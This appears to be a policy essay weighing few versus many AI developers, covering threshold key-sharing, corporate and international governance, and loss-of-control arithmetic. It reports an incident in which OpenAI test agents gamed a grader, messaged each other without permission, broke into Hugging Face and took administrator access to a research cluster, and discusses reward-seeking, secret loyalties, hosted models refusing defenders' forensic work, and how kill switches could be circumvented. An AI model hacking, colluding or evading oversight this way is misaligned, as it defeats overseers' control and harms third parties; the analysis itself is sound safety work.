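Money clearly explains a lot about the companies' positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business helps predict where it stands. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that only they can run, while Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models of any kind. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but kept their best models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models,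 including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. A company could make that choice out of caution or to protect its main product.

Cases in which caution costs a company money are better evidence. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release the model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since customers don't want an agent that does things they never asked for. Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model seems stronger evidence, because some customers would have paid for that ability.

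Staff at competing companies share some of these fears. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), in July 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. These employees were worried about the speed of development and about releases of any kind, so their views are only indirect evidence about releasing weights. But a company whose staff doubt that a model is safe to sell would presumably find it harder to publish the weights.

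Developers probably hold back for both reasons, and while both favor holding back, outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. That will matter when a developer's business changes. Suppose that, in the example with V = −1, four of five developers would lose 0.5 by publishing and the fifth would gain 0.5, and that each adds this loss or gain to its estimate. The four are now much less likely than before to release the harmful model, with a 7% chance each. The fifth has a 31% chance, and the chance that at least one of the five releases it is 48%, not far below the 58% for five developers with no commercial interest.

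A developer that is behind has the most to gain from publishing its model, because it can attract users by giving away what the leaders sell. It may still be able to earn revenue from the model. Moonshot charges large users of Kimi a share of what they earn from it, and Alibaba plans to do the same with its next Qwen model, according to Transformer. If that works, publishing will cost developers less, and more of them will have only safety reasons to hold back.

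## Abuse by the holders, and control that several must share

Safeguards, guarded weights and votes on release all depend on the people in charge of a model wanting to prevent harm. Some of them may want to use the model to take power nobody gave them, or to keep power they were due to give up. Having few holders makes this threat worse, which is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposes merging Western AI projects into one.

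### What a project without rivals could do

People who try to seize a country usually need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to keep working and engineers to keep the power on, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do these jobs, refusals would matter less. The main threat to the plotters would then be people outside their control, who could do little to stop them without comparable AI of their own.

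Forethought points out that competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers to someone who will, whereas a sole project could keep its best systems to itself. Its staff could also more easily give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody, because fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to find it. The project would probably also be closer to the US government than any one of several projects would be, if only because the president has limited time to divide among them.

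The government could write rules against all this, requiring the project to sell access through many companies, publish its risk analyses, and stay out of political lobbying and the media business. Forethought thinks such rules would be less robust than competition, because a project can go back on a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. It also says it has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would make a project obey the rules once it had enormous power.

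Rivals are an imperfect check too. A competitor's experts can look for a secret loyalty in a model that is on sale, but not in one that its developer uses only internally, which is where a plotter would probably keep it. A rival also has to be close behind the leader to act as a check. A gap of a few months may not matter much at today's pace, but it could be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. Forethought suggests that governments could limit the gap by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Selling weights would make theft easier, though, because a thief could steal them from any buyer.

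### When another holder helps

Every new holder is also a possible abuser. Whether adding one makes people safer depends on the kind of abuse. A holder trying to take over a country has to overcome everyone who might resist, so one capable rival may be enough to prevent it. But a holder that wants to sabotage a foreign power grid or release a virus may need only its own model. Rivals with equally good models might punish it afterwards, but that would not undo the harm.

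Suppose that each of n holders has a small chance, a, of attempting a takeover, and that each of the others has a chance, r, of failing to stop it. If these failures are independent, the chance of a successful takeover is roughly

n × a × rⁿ⁻¹

The table uses a = 2%, an invented figure. The last column shows the chance that at least one holder commits an abuse that nobody else can prevent.

| Holders | Takeover, if each rival fails to stop it 30% of the time | Takeover, if each rival fails 90% of the time | Abuse that any holder can commit alone |
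|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

Going from one holder to five cuts the risk of a takeover by a factor of about 25 if the rivals are strong, but more than triples it if they are weak. A second holder lowers the risk only if each would stop the other's attempt more than half the time. This threshold falls as holders are added, so a sixth lowers the risk if each holder would stop another's attempt more than one time in six. The argument for several projects therefore depends heavily on how strong the runner-up is, and a distant second could make a takeover more likely than having no second project.

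The formula understates the benefit of rivals in one respect, because it keeps *a* the same however many holders there are. A director who expects four other companies to resist may never attempt abuse, while a project with no rivals might attract people who would. Nobody knows how large either effect is, but both favour having more holders.

### Several companies under one government

The small numbers in the table depend on the assumption that the rivals would resist independently. If there were a 1% chance that a government took control of all five companies and used them to entrench itself, the 0.08% would rise to about 1.1%.

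American companies are only partly independent of their government, as the order to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline showed. But *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor-research page, reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that a supply-chain designation by the Department of War was unlawful retaliation. A company can therefore defy the government and win, at least while the courts are independent and officials obey them. A president planning to seize power would try to change both conditions early on.

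Five American companies may therefore be a good defence against an ambitious chief executive but a poor one against an ambitious president. Companies in other countries are outside that president's control. A Chinese developer with a comparable model might limit what an American dictator could do to China, but it probably wouldn't help Americans much.

### Many controllers, one model

Threshold control is another way to restrain the holders. If the weights stay in one encrypted file, and three of five parties must combine their pieces of its key, as in Shamir's scheme, one corrupt party cannot use the model alone. If each party independently has a 2% chance of being willing to abuse the model, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.008%.

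That is lower than any figure in the table, and it covers sabotage and viruses as well as takeovers. Co-holders of a shared model can block an action before it starts, whereas rivals can only respond to what a holder does with its own model. Sharing also leaves only one model to steal, although it may run in several places.

Abuses by different holders are less likely to be independent than thefts or accidents are. A thief who breaks into one custodian's office still has to break into the next, but a holder who plots abuse can recruit the others by offering them a share of the gains. Three parties out of five could agree to run the world for their own benefit. It therefore helps to choose parties that would have trouble agreeing on how to divide the gains, such as governments with different interests, a court and an outside safety organisation.

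Armies have long used a simpler version, the two-person rule. At American nuclear missile bases, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops a rogue officer from launching a missile, but it does not restrain the president, because both officers have a duty to obey a launch order and the president can give one without anyone else's consent.

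Custodians of an AI model could have the same problem. If a rule requires signatures from three of five custodians and one minister appoints three of them, that minister alone may in practice be able to secure approval. If the custodians all rely on one company's software to check that enough of them have approved, a few of that company's engineers may be able to run the model with no approvals at all. Somebody therefore has to count how many people could produce all the required signatures.

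### What happens when the file is open

Secret sharing protects a key while its pieces are apart. To run a model, the parties normally have to assemble the key, decrypt the weights and load them onto chips in a data centre. Someone who controls that data centre might then copy the weights and no longer need the other parties.

Special chips can reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware, and only for software that the parties have approved. The parties then have to trust the chip's designer instead. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data that is split so that no single machine ever holds all of it, but they are far too slow for routine use with the largest models. The parties could also put different layers of the model in different countries. This could work, since large models already run across many chips, but producing each word would require sending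 data across several borders.

Even if nobody copies the weights, the parties have to decide what they are approving. If three of them unlock a model for a year, its operators can use it for anything in that time. But the parties could not vote on every request, since a popular model answers billions a day. They would have to vote only on a few kinds of decisions, such as starting a large training run, removing safeguards, or assigning a lot of computing power to a project inside the company. For everything else, they would depend on records that the operators could not alter, and on people who read them.

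High thresholds also cause deadlock, which can be dangerous when the parties need to act quickly, for instance to have the model repair software that an enemy is already attacking. A party that loses too many votes may also leave the arrangement and build a rival model that it can use without the others' consent.

### Several to start, one to stop

The parties can avoid some of these problems by requiring more of them to agree to start an action than to stop it. On railways, for example, a train needs a driver, a signal and a timetable before it can leave, but any passenger can pull the emergency brake. This is because a needless stop usually does much less harm than a crash.

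A party that can refuse to start an AI model can't necessarily stop it once it is running. Once the party has handed over its piece of the key, it cannot take it back, so it needs either a separate switch or an approval that expires. If the hardware locks every night unless the parties renew their approval, a party can stop the model by doing nothing. This is harder to sabotage than a switch, because a plotter who cuts a party's communications also stops the model.

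To illustrate the harm from false stops, suppose that five parties oversee a model and judge independently. Each has a 60% chance of recognising a real abuse and a 2% chance per month of calling for a stop when nothing is wrong. These figures are invented.

| Parties needed to stop the model (out of 5) | Chance of stopping a real abuse | Chance of a needless stop in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.6% |
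| 2 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.008% |

A majority rule for stopping the model would miss nearly a third of the abuses. Whether one party or two should be enough to stop it depends on how much worse a missed abuse is than a needless stop. If real abuse happens in one month out of a hundred, letting any single party stop the model is better than requiring two when a missed abuse is at least 120 times as bad as a needless stop. If abuse happens in one month out of a thousand, the threshold rises to about 1,200 times. A permanent dictatorship would easily meet either threshold, but an executive reading a competitor's messages might not.

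The parties can also reduce the harm from each false stop. For instance, any one party could pause the model for three days, but keeping it off for longer could require three votes. On the figures above, there would be about 1.2 needless pauses a year, or less than four days in total. That would be a nuisance for a chatbot, but even one day without a model that helps to run hospitals or defend computer networks could be deadly, so the parties would need an older model to take over or a way to stop only the suspicious work.

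A stop switch can also be misused. An enemy who wants to disable the model has to corrupt or hack only one of the five parties, so they form a weakest-link system against sabotage. A party could also threaten to use its switch to win concessions on other issues. And a plotter with a hidden copy of the weights would have reason to switch off everyone else's. The power to stop the model should therefore belong to few enough parties that each can protect it, and any party that uses it should have to explain why in public.

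### Anthropic's two special shares

Companies have begun to divide control, mostly by dividing votes rather than keys. The most elaborate case is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes two special shares that carry power but no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

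The trust and the founders mostly decide different things, unlike two keyholders who must both act to open a vault. On a full board of seven, the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three, so the founders have no veto over board decisions. The trust has no vote on ordinary shareholder proposals. They need each other's agreement mainly for steps such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, which Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve.

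Neither share gives anyone direct control of a model. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Executives decide how to train and use Claude, and the board supervises them. If the chief executive abused a model, the trust could appoint directors who would dismiss that executive. That might work against an abuse that took a year, but it would be slow against one that took a week. The rules on release are also vague. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

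The trust's majority also depends on a board seat that was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the filing, notes that the seat, one of four the trust fills, had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive holding the tie-breaking vote. If that rule survived the changes Anthropic made for the share sale, the trust cannot win a split vote until it fills the seat.

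Even with the seat filled, the board can oppose the trust. Its nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and let the employees vote on it, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. So in a serious dispute the trust could be sure of three seats and the founders of three, and the staff would decide the seventh. That may be a reasonable compromise, since the staff are often the first to see an abuse, but they also work for the executives.

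The founders' share has its own threshold. A majority of them decides how to vote it, which at present means four out of seven. If they can't agree, the share follows the split among public shareholders, so a deadlock among the founders hands the decision to other people instead of blocking it. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But if exactly three remain, any two of them will control 50.1% of the votes. The number of people who have to agree will have fallen from four to two without anyone voting to change it. (Two of the seven, Daniela and Dario Amodei, are also brother and sister.)

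The trust's independence from the founders will probably change over time. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors, so the founders' influence may fade, or it may last if trustees keep picking people like themselves. The arrangement also used to be vulnerable to investors. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of them could end it.

Anthropic has protected itself well against investors who want more profit and less caution, which seems to have been its main aim. It has done less to protect everyone else against its own executives. To stop an abuse quickly, a trust would need some direct power over the model, such as a piece of the key or the right to order a pause.

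OpenAI has something closer to that. According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a delegate has to approve a release and the committee can stop it, so releasing a model takes more agreement than halting its release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. The power to halt releases would also be little use against executives who abused a model without releasing it.

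The people whose cooperation a company needs can overrule its board, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous project. If AI takes over most of the staff's work, the staff will lose this power, whether they would have used it to protect an executive or to stop one.

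### A project owned by several countries

Dividing power within one company or country leaves that country's government with power over everyone else. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes a coalition of countries, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built an early global network of communications satellites. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AGI.

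The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. Once other countries had taken up their shares, it would probably need some of their votes too, since all nine founders together would own only 67%.

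The requirement for founders to agree is more important than it looks, and the voting clause of the proposal's draft treaty leaves it out. The clause requires only two thirds of the votes, assigned in proportion to ownership. The United States owns 52%, the other eight founders own 15% between them, and later members and other countries take up the remaining 33% over time. If only the founders could vote at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could make every major decision by itself. It would lose that power only after others had gained another 11 votes.

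The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, possibly with Shamir's method. A plain threshold of six out of nine would let the other founders run the model without the United States, which the United States would presumably refuse. But the project could give the United States a veto by splitting the key into two halves that are useless alone, giving it one half, and sharing the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five can reconstruct it. That would enforce the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but not the two-thirds majority of votes, which also depends on later members.

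Stopping would be easier than starting, because the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. But half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and a complete copy of the weights would have to be there to run the model. A president who wanted to seize the project could send troops to guard the building and technicians to disconnect the switches. To prevent this, the switches would have to take effect before the troops could secure the building, or the hardware would have to shut down when it lost contact with the other founders.

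Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier to negotiate, but much weaker against abuse by the United States, which matters most here. If the United States owned half of the chips and all eight partners destroyed theirs, it would still control its half and would no longer have any partners.

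The other founders have some leverage outside the voting rules. Several are essential to making advanced chips and could cut off supplies. This would hurt a project that still needed to grow, but chips already installed would keep working, perhaps for as long as the project needed them.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single democracy partly because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks. It also thinks that a would-be dictator is less likely to control a group of democratic leaders than to be one of them. Both points seem right, and they are strongest while the treaty is being written, when members can still walk away. Forethought admits that its proposal gives most of humanity little say. It only tentatively prefers such a project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. The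 proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

An international monopoly also gives up the protection of rivals, since nobody outside it would have comparable AI if its internal checks failed. Forethought's earlier note on Western projects describes two compromises between a monopoly and rival developers. Several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Or a central project could train and test the models but be required to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Those companies would notice quickly if the project began keeping its best work for itself, and they would lose money if they stayed quiet.

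## Loss of control: is one failure enough?

Rival developers, votes and split keys can all restrain people who hold AI. They may not restrain an AI system that acts against the wishes of every holder, and having more developers could make it likelier that somebody builds one. The argument for having few developers has four premises:

1. Any developer of very capable AI may lose control of a system.
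2. More developers mean more chances for this to happen.
3. One uncontrolled system could do catastrophic harm.
4. The other developers could not contain it.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is one of the best-known analyses of how AI might escape human control. It lists the number of actors able to deploy dangerous systems among the factors that raise the risk. If all four premises are true, a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

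People who favour several developers mostly think that if one developer's system went rogue, the others could contain it. The other developers would have comparable systems, which might detect the rogue one, protect the computers it tried to enter, or outnumber it. Yoshua Bengio's essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) made a similar proposal for a network of independent non-profit laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI. He wanted several laboratories partly to avoid a single point of failure. Containment would then follow the best-shot rule, because one good enough defender could contain the rogue system.

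These arguments are about different stages. Preventing a system from escaping depends on every developer, while limiting the damage afterwards depends on whoever resists it best. An extra developer makes both escape and containment more likely, so we need to know which effect is larger.

### How good containment has to be

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five developers loses control is 22.6%. Let c₁ be the chance that nobody contains an escaped system when there is only one developer, and c₅ the same chance when there are five. The risk of a catastrophe is then

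5% × c₁ with one developer

22.6% × c₅ with five developers

Five developers are safer than one only if c₅ is less than about 22% of c₁, since 5 ÷ 22.6 is 0.22. For example, if half of all escapes from a sole developer would end in catastrophe, then with five developers fewer than about 11% could. (This counts two escapes in the same period as one. If people had to contain each of them separately, the break-even would be nearer 20%.)

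Even with one developer, c₁ is below 100%, because the developer can try to shut its system down, and governments, cloud companies and ordinary security teams can resist it. These defences would also exist with five developers, so the rivals should be credited only with the protection they add.

The table shows how much that has to be. The last column assumes that each rival has an independent chance of stopping a system that would otherwise escape. As before, the 5% is invented.

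| Developers | Chance that at least one loses control | Break-even for containment failures, compared with one developer | How often each rival must stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 35% | 41% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22% | 31% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 12% | 21% |

With five developers, each rival needs less than a one-in-three chance of success, which doesn't sound hard. As with rivals resisting a human holder's takeover, the requirement gets easier to meet with more developers, but only if the rivals' chances of success are independent.

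### Systems that no rival could stop

If a rogue system has already beaten three defenders, it will probably beat the fourth as well. Let u be the share of otherwise uncontained systems that would defeat every rival, and suppose that each rival stops the rest with probability s. With five developers,

c₅ = c₁ × (u + (1 − u)(1 − s)⁴)

If u is more than 22%, five developers are more dangerous than one, however well they deal with everything else. If u is 10%, each rival has to stop 39% of the remaining systems instead of 31%. At 20%, it has to stop 60% of them.

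Nobody knows what u is, but it could be large for two reasons. A rogue system that released a virus, like a human holder who did so, wouldn't have to defeat other developers' AI. A system could also behave well until it had copies of itself on computers in many countries, and by then the other developers might have little left to defend.

The most capable system is probably the most dangerous one to lose control of. If the leading developer loses control of it, the best remaining defender has only the second-best system. That may be enough while the gap between the two systems is small and the defenders have far more computing power than the rogue system can steal.

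The break-even also depends on how likely each developer is to fail. If the chance were 50% instead of 5%, at least one of five developers would lose control 97% of the time, which is only about twice the risk from a sole developer. Five would then be safer if containment failed about half as often. So someone who is very pessimistic about control has less reason to worry about the number of developers than someone moderately pessimistic. But the pessimist should also expect about two of the four rivals to have lost control of their own systems, which would leave them unable to help much. At 5%, all four rivals would be in control 81% of the time.

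### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. It also meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online anyway. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts.

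The models were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had set many copies of them, or agents, to work on separate tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The agents found ways to leave one another messages without permission, and began sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the program marking the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the later hacking did not raise their scores.

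Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose models had carried it out.

Hugging Face used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruders had done. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

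Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. It later deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights.

This was not a catastrophe. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The agents obtained some internal datasets and login details from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) says they also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. It was also not a full loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because OpenAI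 could still switch the models off once it knew what they were doing.

### What the incident supports

The incident fits the argument for fewer developers. One developer's failure harmed a company that had no part in the test, and the care that other developers took with their own models didn't prevent it. OpenAI is also among the richest and most experienced developers, yet it missed early signs. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July its security staff cleaned up after a related outage, but the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

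Other developers could hardly have foreseen this, because the model that did most of the damage existed only inside OpenAI. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem, and that outside testers need the same access as employees. Competitors have much less access than employees and aren't likely to get more. In a case like this, they can help only once the rogue system has reached somebody else's computers.

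OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents early. It already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack computer systems in these tests more than 100-fold. Sam (2026) observes in a sceptical newsletter, *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, that some people see such incidents simply as evidence of slapdash security and testing. If they are right, the risk is still real, because a developer can lose control through carelessness as well as through some deep problem with AI. But developers could then reduce their 5% a good deal with measures they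 already have.

However, Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, did contain the attack on its own systems, and it did so without the best AI. The research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GLM-5.2 was roughly level with the older GPT-5.5, according to reports cited by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. This is some evidence that defenders can manage with a slightly less capable model. Forlini also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards and doesn't name the model that detected the attack.

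It helped that more than one developer existed. If OpenAI had been the only one, Hugging Face would have had to ask it for help before OpenAI knew that its own models were the attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI admitted its part, he said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His business depends on open models, so we would expect him to say this, but he seems to be right on the narrow point about permission.

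However, a developer can approve defenders in advance and give them a model that won't refuse, which is easier than adding more developers. OpenAI has since done this for Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

In the break-even calculation, most of the containment belongs in c₁, because Hugging Face has its own security staff and monitoring and would have them even if there were only one AI developer. The rivals added a model that sped up the investigation, though some rivals' models only refused to help. So the incident suggests that people can sometimes contain a rogue system, but it gives little reason to think that containment would fail less than 22% as often with five developers as with one.

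It is also weak evidence about u. OpenAI found that the agents were fixated on a narrow goal, getting the answers to a test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to survive being switched off, and the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. A system that wanted to stay out of human control would have had more reason to hide and to copy itself. Beating the agents of July 2026 is encouraging, but it isn't much of a test of how defenders would do against a stronger system with broader aims.

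### Would several developers fail together?

The 22.6% figure depends on developers failing independently. If they share a flaw, for instance in how they train their models, the would-be defenders may have failed too.

Suppose, as with the custodians of a key, that 1 percentage point of each developer's 5% risk of losing control comes from a common cause. At least one of the five then loses control 19.4% of the time, and all five do 1% of the time, leaving nobody to help with containment. If containment then fails as often as it does for a sole developer, five developers are safer than one when it fails less than about 22% as often in the remaining cases, which is almost the same break-even point as before.

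Sharing a flaw hardly affects whether several developers are safer than one, but it sharply limits how much safer they can be. Even if the rivals could contain every separate failure, the shared 1% risk would remain, so five developers could be at most five times as safe as one. If half of each developer's risk were shared, they could be at most twice as safe.

The most likely source of a shared flaw is reinforcement learning (RL), which all the leading developers use. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Behaviour that scores well is not always what the developer wanted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as by writing software that contains the expected answers to its tests or playing down problems with their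 work.

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is how strongly an individual shows the trait, w is its fitness (roughly, how many offspring it has), and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. In RL, a model's possible answers replace the individuals, and reward replaces fitness.

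In a toy experiment, an action's reward depended only on its quality. The experimenters added a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among good actions, and the trait spread during training. When they made it more common among bad actions, it declined. A trait that no action showed at the start could not spread.

If this holds for large models, two developers can end up with the same flaw without sharing code or staff, as long as they reward similar things and start from models in which the same traits correlate with success. Both conditions are plausible, since developers train on much of the same text and compete for the same customers. But a developer that managed to remove a trait before RL began would face less risk from it.

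One trait that might spread this way is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing that, even if users or developers want something else. It matters for loss of control because a reward-seeking model can look perfectly obedient as long as it expects a grader to be watching. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this trait by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model cares only about what its developer wants, and the second should be more honest if the model is a reward-seeker.

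They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had become much more sensitive to what it thought the grader rewarded, and on several other tasks this sensitivity also tended to grow with more training.

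Højmark and colleagues also collected signs of the same trait at more than one company. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. The testing organisation METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The Hugging Face incident looks related, since the agents kept hacking to satisfy a check they wrongly believed the grader made. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

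The flaw doesn't seem to be universal. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may have had too little RL, or RL on too narrow a range of tasks. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely because thinking about the grader helps on every task, while a specialized trick helps on only one kind. If either explanation is right, the flaw is most likely to be shared by the leading developers, which train most and on the widest range of tasks, and the containment argument relies on those same developers.

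Models can also turn out differently even when their training is almost the same. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order and let it choose its own reward. The results ranged from a model that claimed to have feelings to one that declared its own answers perfect. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and letting a model reward itself removes the pressure that would make commercial models alike. Still, the experiment shows that small random differences can grow during training, so models under the same pressure need not fail in the same way at the same moment.

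Measurement may settle some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. If several developers published these figures for their own training, outsiders could estimate how much of the risk is shared, instead of choosing between 1 point and 2.5. The leading developers seem likely to share some of it, but nobody can say how much yet. A shared cause at least makes a remedy easier to share. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, and its competitors could do the same.

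### Would AI systems join forces or fight?

If several developers lost control at once, the rogue systems might still get in each other's way. Systems with different goals would have reason to compete for the same computers and money. If two were evenly matched, people might decide the outcome by helping one defeat the other, even if they couldn't defeat either system alone. This helps most when one of the two is a system people can trust. Otherwise they would only be choosing which rogue system wins, and a fight between two systems that each controlled factories or power stations could do a lot of damage.

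Having several developers makes it very likely that at least one has a trustworthy system. Even if each of five systems has a 50% chance of failing, all five fail only 3% of the time, provided the failures are independent. But people also have to know which system to trust, and a rogue one might accuse the others. They could go with the majority. If each system has a 5% chance of failing, at least three of the five are sound 99.9% of the time. If a common cause also made all five fail 1% of the time, that figure would fall to about 98.9%. At a 50% chance of failure each, the majority is right only half the time.

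Agreement between AI systems is most convincing when their designs are unrelated, because two copies of one model could more easily coordinate a lie. But even agreement between unrelated designs is less reassuring than it sounds, because good models from different companies often make the same mistakes and are lenient towards models that resemble them.

The July incident shows that AI agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes without anyone planning it. The agents had separate tasks and no permission to communicate, yet some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI thinks this came from training agents to work in teams, so any developer that does the same might see the same side effect. But all the agents came from one company, so the incident is only weak evidence about whether one developer's systems would cooperate with another's.

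The agents also did not all work together. Some read the messages, concluded that the others were doing something wrong, and declined to take part. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others got in each other's way by accident and ignored requests to pause. If even agents from one company split like this, we can't assume that systems from five companies would conspire.

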